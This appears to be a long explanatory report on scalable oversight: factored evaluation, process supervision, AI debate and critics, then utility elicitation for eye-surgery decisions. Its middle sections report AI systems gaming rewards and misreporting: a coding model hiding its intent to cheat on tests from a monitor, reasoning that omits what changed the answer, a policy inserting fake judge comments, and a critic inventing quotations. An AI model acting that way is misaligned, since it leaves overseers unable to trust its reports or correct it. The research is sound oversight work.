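The judges found some bad steps. When Ought took the 25th percentile of the judges' estimates for each step, nine trees for false claims had a step below 25%, compared with one tree for a true claim. But the experiment did not show that depth 2 worked better than depth 1, and the proposal depends on deeper trees making harder questions manageable. Ought's staff wrote both the claims and the trees, and chose claims that suited depth 2, so the results may not hold for claims chosen by others.

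### Missing evidence and scattered meaning

Ought examined nine false claims that judges had accepted under the 25th-percentile setting. In eight, the judges had not noticed that a crucial piece of evidence was absent. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese Communism and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. None of them connected the excitement to the politics, though together they seem to support the claim. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history.

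The second expert saw the gap but couldn't show it, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and no sentence in a review states what the review leaves out. A patient judging an argument for eye surgery could have the same problem. The argument might accurately quote a trial on complications and satisfaction, but the quoted passages might not mention that the trial excluded everyone with a thin cornea. A patient with a thin cornea would then have no reason to ask about the exclusion.

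Other errors arose because the meaning of a review was spread over the whole text. One claim was that a film was about high-school activists, based on phrases that called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Anyone who read the full review would realise that they were immature adults, since one had finished college. But that impression came from remarks scattered across perhaps 5,000 characters of text, and a rebuttal could quote only 200. The claim was more likely true than not given the quotation alone, but less than 10% likely given the whole review.

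This also led judges to reject true claims. One review only implied that the film was good, through a paragraph describing the heroine's small humiliations with obvious sympathy, and no single sentence from that paragraph conveyed much praise. Ought expected larger trees to help in such cases, since they could hold more quotations and explanations, but did not test this. It also proposed, but did not test, letting people write rebuttals in their own words, which would have let the second expert point out the missing link in the argument about China.

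### How errors accumulate

Under the weakest-link rule, a sound argument is less likely to pass when its tree is larger. If each step of a sound argument passes independently with the same probability *s*, an argument with *n* steps passes with probability *s*ⁿ. Ought's depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average, so we would expect a recall of 0.42 if judges passed about 81% of sound steps.

The number of steps grows quickly with depth. If each claim rests on three subclaims, a depth-2 tree has 1 + 3 = 4 steps, a depth-3 tree has 13 and a depth-5 tree has 121. The table shows how often a completely sound argument would pass.

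| Sound steps that judges pass | Depth 2 (4 steps) | Depth 3 (13 steps) | Depth 5 (121 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 25% | 0.0003% |
| 95% | 81% | 51% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 96% | 88% | 30% |

Ought hoped to eventually use depth-5 trees. At that depth, judges would accept 80% of sound arguments only if they wrongly rejected no more than about one sound step in 540.

Voting reduces these errors if the judges make them independently. With five judges who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 99.1% of the time, and a sound depth-5 argument passes 35% of the time instead of almost never. Checking one such argument takes 605 judgements. Voting does little about errors that most judges share, such as overlooking the missing evidence in the film reviews, because five people who see the same four plausible subclaims may all miss the same gap.

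A looser rule, such as accepting an argument if 95% of its steps pass, would reject fewer sound arguments. But a dishonest expert needs only one false step, and would put it where judges are least likely to notice it.

### Supervising the process

Ought stopped its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and turned to Elicit, which began as a tool for people making forecasts. In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, who ran Ought's operations, gave a more general reason for splitting up questions by contrasting two ways to build a machine learning system. *Outcome-based supervision* rewards the system for its final result, and training determines how it gets there. *Process-based supervision* divides the work into steps that people understand, and trains or checks each step on its own.

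People already trust some things because of how they were made. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space, which nobody had seen it do, because they understood each part and the plan that connected them. Systematic reviews of medical research earn trust in a similar way. The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool* describes how reviewers document every step, from searching for studies to assessing their quality, which makes it harder to pick only the studies that support a preferred conclusion. A typical review takes 10 to 14 months.

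Ought illustrates the process with someone deciding whether to take iron supplements. For eye surgery, the system would first establish which operation the person is considering and what they hope to gain. It would then search for studies and check whether each one included people with similar eyes, assigned the operation at random, and had an acceptable risk of bias. It would discard studies that failed these checks and summarise the rest, or broaden the question and search again if none remained. Someone could check each step today, without waiting ten years to see how the patient fares.

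Ought's second argument is that outcome-based training encourages reward hacking, which in a very capable system might extend to corrupting the measurement. Systems have fewer opportunities for this if people understand what each component does and why it should do it well.

Ought conceded that outcome-based training is very attractive. Training all of a system's parts together can almost always improve its performance on any single measure, but the parts then stop doing the separate jobs that people assigned to them. In both image recognition and language processing, systems trained as a whole replaced earlier ones built from hand-designed stages. A developer who can measure the final result will therefore be tempted to give up the separate steps. That temptation is weaker for questions such as whether to have surgery, where no such measure exists.

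### Elicit

By 2022, Ought's Elicit was an assistant for reviewing research literature. It used language models for separate tasks, such as searching, summarising and classifying papers, and combined them into one workflow. Ought described this design as an implementation of factored cognition in its *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session. In April 2022, Ought reported that about 1,500 people used Elicit each month.

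Elicit now says that more than 5 million researchers trust it, a figure that isn't comparable with monthly users. It searches 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trials, and cites specific sentences in the source for each claim it generates. It has also moved towards more autonomous work. *AI-powered research is now multiplayer* (Mohanty and Annamalai, 2026) describes how it went from gathering and summarising evidence to offering a research agent, and then to shared projects in which teams can reuse an expert's way of working, including which sources to check and which questions to ask.

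Checking a sentence-level citation is close to answering the bottom question of Ought's tree, since anyone can compare a claim with the sentence it cites. Such citations are less useful for spotting studies that the search missed. AI Search Evidence Wiki, a collection of published evaluations of such tools, reports that more of what Elicit's searches returned was relevant (higher precision) than in the searches behind completed reviews, but that they missed more of the relevant studies (lower sensitivity). Elicit's results also varied when people repeated a search. A patient could confirm every citation in a report on eye surgery and still not learn about the trial that mattered most, much as Ought's judges overlooked evidence that nobody had quoted.

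The same collection reports that Elicit makes mistakes when extracting data from papers, more with some kinds of data than others, and recommends that people check the results. It also reports that combining human and model judgements of study quality may help with simple checklists, but helps much less when the assessment depends on context. This fits Ought's experience that some steps remain hard however finely one splits the question.

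### Whether hard questions can be split

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argues that people are bad at splitting intellectual problems, and he cites ordinary companies as evidence. Departments misunderstand one another even when everyone is honest and wants to help, because few people are good at coordinating work and explaining it to other departments. In his example, a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve works with a lawyer who knows contract law. They usually write a worse contract than a business owner who also knows the law, although people have had centuries and plenty of money to solve this problem.

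He also cites a relay experiment in which each person worked on a programming puzzle for a few minutes and left notes for the next. A participant told him that people mostly repeated one another's work until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in one turn. Another participant, commenting on *Solving math problems by relay*, compares it to returning to one's own unfinished work. Without good notes about what to do next, each newcomer has to spend time working out what had been done. However, the relay tested whether people could solve a problem in pieces, and judging a finished answer in pieces may be easier.

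Christiano and colleagues had anticipated the comparison with human organisations. They argued that copies of one model don't compete for promotion or pursue conflicting preferences, and can work one after another for as long as necessary. They also argued that organisations often outperform individuals despite their problems. Others add that a developer could work out one elaborate set of working habits and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth replies that small firms whose staff share a goal still struggle to coordinate. He also thinks that large trees would favour persuasive messages, because even well-meaning judges will pass on an answer that impresses them, whether or not it is true.

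This problem is more serious the more the parts of a question affect one another. A judge can check the price of an operation without knowing its complication rate. The importance of dry eyes is harder to judge separately, because it depends on whether the person works at a screen all day, already uses eye drops, or would gladly put up with dry eyes to be rid of glasses. A judge who sees only the dry-eye step needs to be given those facts, and someone first has to realise that they matter.

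*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives some support to this concern, since it found that adding up separate criteria damaged medical answers more than using one overall rating did. This is weak evidence about deeper trees, because a rubric has only one level of splitting and its criteria do not build on one another as subclaims do.

Mathematics suits step-by-step checking better than open-ended questions do, because each step in a proof or calculation is right or wrong regardless of who is asking. In OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), people labelled individual steps in solutions as right or wrong, and a model trained on those labels chose among many attempts at each competition problem. It picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, against 72% for a model trained only on final answers.

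### Whether the stated steps are the ones used

Checking the steps shows how a system reached its answer only if the system used those steps. Christiano and colleagues say that their trained model generally won't follow the procedure that produced its training examples, and may treat a problem as a whole. They regard this as an advantage because solving a problem piece by piece can be very inefficient. But it also means that a sound way of splitting questions during training does not guarantee that the trained model reasons soundly.

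Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* makes a similar objection to systems that print each step for a person to approve. The printed plan may have little to do with the computation that produced it. Training rewards steps that look good to the person checking them, so he expects the explanations to become more elaborate and gradually turn into manipulation where the checker can't verify them.

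Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) measured how often models' written reasoning mentions something that changed their answer. It gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When the hint made a model switch to that answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the surgery case, a model might list risks and benefits clearly without mentioning that the asker's obvious enthusiasm had determined its answer. These models are now old, and the rates may differ for current ones.

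Penalising a model for bad reasoning can teach it to hide that reasoning. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a second model could read a coding model's reasoning and often catch it cheating on its tests. When they trained the coding model to avoid reasoning that looked like cheating, it learned to cheat without writing down its intention.

One reply is to make the steps so small that hidden reasoning matters little. If a model only has to say whether a trial assigned patients randomly, a person can check the answer against the paper, however the model reached it. This is close to what Ought intended. Byrnes accepts that severely limiting the thinking in each step would make such a system safer, but doubts that it could then do much useful work.

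Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, favours a version that allows long hidden reasoning within a step. A person judges each proposed step in advance, and training never uses the results of carrying it out, so a step that looks harmless gets no reward for helping the model cheat later. A team at Google DeepMind tested this idea in 2025 as *MONA*, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded the model when the program passed, which taught it to write easy tests. With MONA, the reward for the tests depended only on a judge's assessment of them, and the model did not learn to make them easy.

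Byrnes agrees that this removes one route to dangerous behaviour, but expects it to become laborious as systems grow more capable. A good tenth step often depends on everything the system learned in the first nine, so the person checking it might have to repeat most of the work to recognise that it is good.

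## Having models argue and criticise before a judge

In debate, a second model looks for bad steps in the first model's argument and is rewarded for finding them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train models on questions too hard for a person to judge directly.

### The debate game

1. Two models receive the same question, and each states an answer.
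2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A judge who knows less than they do reads the exchange and decides which model said the most useful true things.
4. One model's gain is the other's loss, and training makes each more likely to argue in ways that win.

The two models can be copies of one policy, so they are equally strong. They may give the same answer, and the rules never require either to defend a falsehood. By contrast, Ought told one of its experts to deceive the judge. After training, a user needs only the opening answer.

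The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a model that lies will usually lose to one that points out the lie, so training should favour honesty. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test for each kind of question and judge.

A debate can be short because it follows a single disputed point. In one example, Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below about a billion, and the judge cannot count them. Alice must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. She then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat the process. After about 30 rounds they disagree about one number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

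Irving and colleagues generalise this example with a theorem from the study of computation. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy for human judges, because the theorem assumes the judge never errs on the final check.

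Their experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple image classifier that saw only a few pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the liar didn't have to name a digit at the start. Neither player could misreport a pixel, so lying was harder than it is in conversation.

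### A debate about eye surgery

In an imagined debate, Alice recommends laser surgery to the person in glasses because it will save money and time over ten years. Bob replies that the person's corneas are too thin. Alice points to a measurement showing that they are thicker than the clinic's minimum. Bob drops that objection and says the trial Alice took her complication rate from left out people with dry eyes, which this patient has. Alice says the soreness would probably pass within six months, and Bob says the surgery isn't worth six months of sore eyes.

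| Disputed claim | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| The corneas are too thin for the operation | The patient's measurements and the clinic's written limit |
| The trial left out people with dry eyes | The trial's list of exclusions |
| Surgery costs less than ten years of glasses | Price lists, plus a guess about future prices |
| The trial's results still apply to this patient | Medical judgement, perhaps helped by other studies |
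| Six months of sore eyes is worse than ten years of glasses | The patient's own preferences |

The patient could settle the first two disputes by reading a page a debater points to. Bob can also say in his own words what Alice's source leaves out, which Ought's rules did not allow. Settling the fourth dispute still takes expertise, and no source can settle the last.

A debate that follows one disputed point also works less well when a decision depends on many considerations of moderate weight. For such decisions, Irving and colleagues suggest that one model summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work when the considerations simply add up, but are unsure whether it works otherwise.

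### Early tests with a hidden text

Early tests of debate with language gave the judge less information than the debaters had. Before *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debates of one or two turns had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. In that study, people judged debates about a passage they could see only through the debaters' quotations. The study compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. Across studies from 2023 and 2024, judges did better with debate than with an adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). Many of the human judges' mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

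That comparison favours debate, because a judge who always believes such an adviser is right only half the time. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an AI judge that believed its adviser about 90% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports training a better-calibrated judge. Debate was still the only arrangement it tested in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

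The advantage shrank when judges could read the passage themselves. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) take this as a sign that some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than from better checking of arguments. Finding evidence would still help a patient who has never read a trial of eye surgery.

### Judges who already have an opinion

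People considering surgery have usually heard something about it already. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with advice from a single adviser on 121 claims about COVID-19. The judges held strong and differing beliefs about the disease. The paper concluded that debate helped them assess the claims.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, will probably also be wrong about American policy towards them. In the main debate condition, each person chose a statement,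 read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Carro and colleagues also had AI models act as judges.

| Judge | Method | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3 | 79.0 |
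| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Human judges improved by a statistically significant amount with debate, but they were still wrong in more than four cases out of ten, compared with five for guessing. Some of the improvement may also have come from people changing their minds at random, which alone would move a group from 41% towards 50%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which would give the final figure a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

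Confident judgements were more often right. Those made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about a quarter of all judgements. Combining several people's votes raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

Among the AI judges in the table, the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant, but the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true or false general belief, debate tended to reinforce that belief. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. This is a problem for training because the judge is usually a model.

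### Critics that point out errors

In a simpler arrangement, one model answers and another criticises the answer. Elasky and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2024 in which such criticism helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics also invented flaws. In the 2022 research, larger models gave answers that were harder to criticise, but they were also better critics.

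Whether critics help more than they mislead depends partly on the judge. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles with known answers. In each pair, a stronger model wrote and defended an answer, a copy of that model acted as critic by agreeing or disagreeing with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. Adding the critic significantly improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs and made no measurable difference in the other two. In those three pairs, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as they did without the critic. A single criticism gave most of the benefit, and further exchanges added nothing measurable.

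The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once the critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. A patient considering surgery could easily check a criticism such as "the trial left out people with dry eyes", but would mostly have to trust one such as "the surgeon's figures are optimistic", which might be equally true.

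### Training with debate

The experiments with Claude and with critics used debate to help a judge, without training the debaters to win. Training is a harder test because it rewards any argument that sways the judge, including a bad one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran such a test at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which a model provides the reward.)

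One policy solved a problem as Alice and criticised the solution as Bob. The judge, a weaker model (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite), gave eight verdicts on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six favoured Alice, Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but, in this setup, used them only to measure the results. For comparison, they trained one policy without Bob and another with rewards based on the correct answers.

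| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the accuracy gap between training with the judge alone and training with known answers, but that gap was under five percentage points. The larger benefit came later in training. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, whereas adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak. This would be useful for open-ended questions, where nobody can measure accuracy to decide when to stop training.

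Without a critic, the policy learned to insert comments pretending to come from the judge, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its solutions contained them. Debate prevented this but encouraged other tricks. In early runs with no word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this but left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

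Bob also disregarded an instruction to be honest. The researchers told him to confirm correct solutions but rewarded him only when Alice lost, so he learned to complain about ambiguities in the problem's wording. With a weaker judge, he invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question. Letting Alice reply made that judge more accurate, although she also started using capital letters and making accusations.

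In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the right verdict, whichever it was. Bob improved only slowly, although a version trained to give the verdict directly learned to do so accurately. A model can therefore recognise an error without being able to convince a weaker judge of it.

It is still uncertain whether critics need training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training in 2026 by sampling many answers and selecting those that a judge scored highest. On programming problems, when the judge had no critic, stronger selection made answers win more often but made them correct less often. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, but selecting the most effective criticisms gave no further measurable gain. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, so they could easily have missed a small benefit. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues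 found no improvement over the judge alone in early tests with a critic that did not train alongside Alice.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could always work out which of Alice's counts was wrong. Sometimes a debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Researchers call this the *obfuscated-argument problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, illustrates it with the question of whether a number is prime.

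Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 100 ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. Only her claim about the range containing the smaller prime is false. A quick test can show Bob that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them could be infeasible for any computer. If he must choose one range to dispute, he has a 1% chance of picking the right one. Alice may not know which claim is false either.

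The judge can't solve this by rejecting every argument that Bob calls flawed, because Bob could also call a sound argument flawed. A case for deploying an AI system could have the same problem if it rests on hundreds of plausible claims about tests and safeguards, one of which is false.

*Prover-estimator debate* no longer requires Bob to find the mistake.

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
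2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice chooses the subclaim where she thinks his estimate is most wrong, and they repeat the process on that subclaim.
4. When they reach a claim simple enough to check, a trusted checker decides whether it is true. The rewards depend on how well Bob's estimates hold up.

In the example, Bob can give each range a 99% chance of containing no factor. This estimate is badly wrong only for the range that does contain one, and Alice can't point to that range if she can't tell which it is. On any other range, Bob is off by only one percentage point.

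*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method's theoretical guarantees. The first is *stability*, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change how likely the main claim is to hold. Alice's argument about the 100 ranges isn't stable, because the number is prime only if all 100 claims are true, so it matters a lot whether each claim has a probability of 99% or 100%. The method therefore needs honest debaters to have more stable arguments available. The second assumption is *provability*, which means that a manageable number of splits leads to claims the checker can settle. The third is that Bob makes the best possible estimates given how Alice splits her claims.

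The surgery question only partly meets these conditions. A case based on several separate reasons might be stable, and some of its claims can be checked against a trial report or a measurement. But no outside checker can decide whether sore eyes are worse than wearing glasses.

Guan and Hou tried to train small language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to play this game on reading-comprehension questions, but the models didn't learn it. In the 1-billion-parameter version, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover barely changed. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims drifted away from the original claim and the estimates stayed near 50%. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can teach, and say it doesn't refute the theory. We can learn little about how capable models would do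 from models that can't split a claim coherently, and the experiment never tested arguments with a hidden flaw.

### Whether opposed persuaders cancel out

The main objection to debate is that it trains models to persuade. Irving and colleagues raised this objection themselves, and it has become more serious as models have improved. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a June preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament, even when the experts chose their subjects, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

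Defenders of debate can reply that each persuader faces an equally good opponent. The Bradley-Terry formula used earlier for people's preferences shows when this would work. Suppose being right gives a debater a 0.4-point advantage, so a judge sides with the truth 60% of the time when the two models are equally persuasive. If both models become 2 points more persuasive, the increases cancel and the figure stays at 60%. If only the model defending the wrong answer improves, the figure falls to 17%.

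Now suppose the asker hopes the wrong answer is true, and this hope is worth 0.85, as in the earlier example of sycophancy. The models' skills still cancel out, but the asker's hope does not, and the judge picks the right answer only 39% of the time. A skilled debater might also learn to exploit this hope.

The preprint tests AI against people, so it can't show how well two AI persuaders would offset each other. The debate experiments give mixed evidence on this. In the study by Carro and colleagues, human judges moved towards the truth after reading equally capable debaters, while Claude Sonnet 4 held more strongly to the belief it had been given. In the DeepMind experiment, Alice and Bob were the same model, but Bob still dominated until the researchers limited his words, because the judge favoured long criticism and this helped only him.

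Word limits may also help when the judges are human. The preprint attributes AI's advantage to how quickly it supplies large amounts of information. Coached human experts could match an AI that was limited to human speed and message length. A word limit would reduce this advantage, but the model could still choose which facts to leave out, and its opponent would have to use part of its own word limit to supply them.

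Better judges are another defence. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), judges with greater general ability were more successful in debates on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Elasky and colleagues note that success in the same study fell as the supervised system became stronger relative to its supervisor. Debate may therefore extend what a judge can assess but still require a capable judge.

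### From known answers to open questions

Researchers can measure whether debate leads judges to the truth only on questions whose answers the researchers already know. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts solving equations, where the most convincing answer is also the most accurate, with choosing a restaurant or an immigration policy.

The reading-comprehension results are most relevant to the parts of the surgery question that a document can settle. A debater who quotes a clinical trial's list of excluded patients helps the judge in much the same way as one who quotes a story the judge cannot see. The results on mathematics and code show that a critic can help a judge follow reasoning, but those problems have definite answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that, on subjective questions, a model judge may be much less able to distinguish sound reasoning from flattering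 or merely plausible arguments.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) tested debate on subjective questions. The researchers recorded which position each model favoured before the debate, and found that models argued more persuasively for that position than against it. They regard this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The result suggests that debate can favour sincerity, but a sincere model can still give poor advice, for example if its training has made it too inclined to recommend surgery.

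Debate could also show why a question has no single answer. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a model that admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission. On the surgery question, Alice could argue that the right choice depends on how much the person minds dry eyes. To beat her, Bob would have to show that one option is better however much they mind. The judge would need to accept "it depends" only when a model defends it successfully, because otherwise models would learn to say it about every question.

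## Fitting the answer to the asker's own values

Alice claims that the right choice depends on how much someone minds dry eyes, and many other medical decisions depend on the patient's values in the same way. Krumholz (2013), in *Variations in Health Care, Patient Preferences, and High-Quality Decision-Making*, calls decisions *preference-sensitive* if they involve considerable trade-offs and no option is better in every way. Two people with the same eyes and the same facts may need different answers because they value the results differently.

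The Dartmouth Atlas Project's *Preference-sensitive care* contrasts a broken hip, which surgeons almost always repair, with early breast cancer, where removing the whole breast and removing only the tumour lead to about the same survival. Removing only the tumour saves the breast but can mean radiation and a risk that the cancer returns. In 1992–93, 48% of older women with early breast cancer in Elyria, Ohio, had only the tumour removed, compared with less than 12% in Columbus. Women's wishes probably don't differ that much between two Ohio cities, so the project attributes the gap mainly to surgeons' opinions. A policy trained on records of what patients did would learn these local habits too.

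### The surgery decision in numbers

Decision analysts compare such options by giving each result a *utility*, usually on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health. Suppose that good sight without glasses has a utility of 1.00, that life with a lasting complication has a utility of 0.85, and that 10% of patients have such a complication. With these invented numbers, surgery is worth

0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.985.

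Two people who face the same risk from an operation can both be right to choose differently if they value life with glasses differently. Someone who rates it at 0.99 should decline the operation, while someone who rates it at 0.97 should accept.

The *break-even risk* is the complication rate at which surgery and glasses are equally good. If *G* is the utility of a good result, *C* that of a complication and *W* that of wearing glasses, it is

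*p*₀ = (*G* − *W*) / (*G* − *C*).

This gives 0.01/0.15, or 6.7%, for the first person and 0.03/0.15, or 20%, for the second. If a better technique cut the complication rate to 5%, both should have surgery, and at 25% neither should. Their values lead to different answers only when the complication rate is between 6.7% and 20%.

Suppose that half of all patients are like the first person and half like the second. Advising everyone to have surgery raises average utility by 0.005, because one half gains 0.015 and the other loses 0.005. Advising each person according to their own rating raises it by 0.0075. A policy given no information about the asker would do best by always recommending surgery, so training on the average result would teach it to give half its users the wrong advice.

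Real figures are harder to fit into this calculation. *Refractive Eye Surgery*, a guide for family doctors, reports that dry eye persists in up to 20% of patients and that up to 20% may have new visual disturbances, particularly when driving at night. Sight-threatening complications are rare. Many of the lasting complaints are presumably mild, so 0.85 may be too low for them. But many patients still need glasses after surgery, especially in dim light and as they age, so 1.00 may be too high for a good result.

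### Guessing what patients want

Doctors often guess what their patients want, and they can guess badly. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) cites a study in which doctors believed that 71% of breast cancer patients rated keeping their breast as a top priority, while the figure among patients was 7%. The paper also describes Susan, a 78-year-old with heart failure who has her breast removed on her doctor's advice. Afterwards she learns that a friend chose hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else first, and realises she would have preferred that too. The hospital would have investigated if a laboratory mix-up had led to the surgery, but nobody records Susan's case as an error. As a result, nobody learns from it, and a reward based on her medical file would count the advice as a success.

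Patients who are suitable for an operation may also not want it. In a Canadian study described by the Dartmouth Atlas Project, doctors examined people with knee pain and identified those suitable for surgery. Only 14% of these patients wanted it.

### Measuring a utility

Researchers have two main ways of asking people directly. One is the *time trade-off*, in which people say how many of their remaining years they would give up to be free of a condition. *Quality of life in age-related macular degeneration* gives the example of someone who expects to live another 20 years and would give up 10 of them for perfect health, so the condition has a utility of 0.5. For someone with 50 years left, the dividing line of 0.985 in the surgery example corresponds to giving up nine months.

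In the *standard gamble*, a person imagines a treatment that would either restore perfect health or kill them at once, and states the highest risk of death they would accept. A risk of 1% gives their condition a utility of 0.99, and a risk of 3% gives it 0.97.

Dou, Xu and colleagues tried both methods on 477 short-sighted people in China who were about to have laser eye surgery (*Psychometric properties and comparison of four health utility approaches among myopia patients*, 2023). Their gamble used a risk of blindness instead of death. The median utility was 0.98 with the time trade-off and 0.99 with the gamble. In the invented example, surgery is the better choice at 0.98 and glasses are better at 0.99. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because zero means death in the time trade-off and blindness in the gamble. But the methods also gave different results for which people minded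 their short sight more, with agreement of only 0.111, where 1 would be perfect. Li, Wang and colleagues had also found poor agreement for individuals among 442 people awaiting surgery, although the averages were similar (*Utility values among myopic patients in mainland China*, 2014).

Some of the disagreement comes from the way people think about risk and time. Many fear a loss more than they value an equal gain, give small probabilities too much weight, or care less about distant years than near ones. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured these tendencies in 99 students and corrected their answers for them. If we ignore the misweighting of probabilities, their correction for the standard gamble is

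*U* = *p* / (*p* + λ(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the lowest chance of success the person would accept and λ is how much more heavily losses count than gains. Someone who insists on a 99% chance seems to rate their condition at 0.99. If losses count double for them, the corrected figure is 0.99/1.01, or 0.98, and the advice changes from glasses to surgery.

The correction removed the differences between the two methods for all three health states in the study. But each session took about 55 minutes, a long time to question a patient, and it isn't obvious that advice should correct for a fear of loss. Someone who dreads damaging their sight may see that dread as a good reason to keep their glasses.

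The questions are also hypothetical, though this may matter less than it seems. In *Hypothetical Bias in the SG and TTO*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2026) ran experiments with 498 Dutch students and 1,298 Americans and found that a scoring scheme designed to reward truthful answers made no difference. Introducing a default did shift answers to the time trade-off, but not to the gamble.

That default effect suggests that some people work out an answer during the questioning instead of reporting one they already had. Few people have considered how many months of life they would give up for good eyesight. Rewarding honesty can't help people who don't yet know what they think, and a different first question may lead them to a different answer.

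Even a settled answer may rest on a poor forecast of how an outcome will feel. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues repeatedly asked 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people about their mood over a week. The patients' moods were about as good as those of the healthy people, who had expected dialysis to make them much less happy. Someone considering eye surgery might rate permanent glare at 0.85 but live with it at 0.95 once used to it. Surgery would then be worth 0.995, so even the person who rates glasses at 0.99 should have it. People also get used to glasses, and to no longer needing them, so adaptation doesn't always favour the operation. Whether the earlier or the later rating should count is also partly a question of values.

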